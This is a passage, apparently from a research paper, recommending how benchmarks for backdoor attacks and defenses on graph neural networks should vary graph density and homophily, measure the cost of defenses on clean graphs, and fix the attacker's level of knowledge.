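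**Host graphs.** A benchmark should include both sparse and dense graphs at high and low levels of homophily, so that density and homophily do not always change together, as they do between Cora and Squirrel. For node classification, it should also report ASR separately for nodes with few neighbors and nodes with many.

A benchmark should also measure how much each defense reduces performance on an unpoisoned graph, by comparing it with a tuned network without a defense and with a network that ignores edges. The comparison with the network that ignores edges would reveal a defense that protects the model by discarding the graph's structure, as GNNGuard does on Chameleon.

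Ngo and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are built to defeat a particular defense, because they assumed that neither side knows the other's method. A backdoor benchmark should test at least two levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker who knows nothing about the defense must use the same settings against every defense. An attacker who has the defense's code may train against it, within a fixed limit on computing time. Every attacker in a comparison should have the same level of knowledge. SPEAR's published results mix the two levels because they use defense-specific settings.
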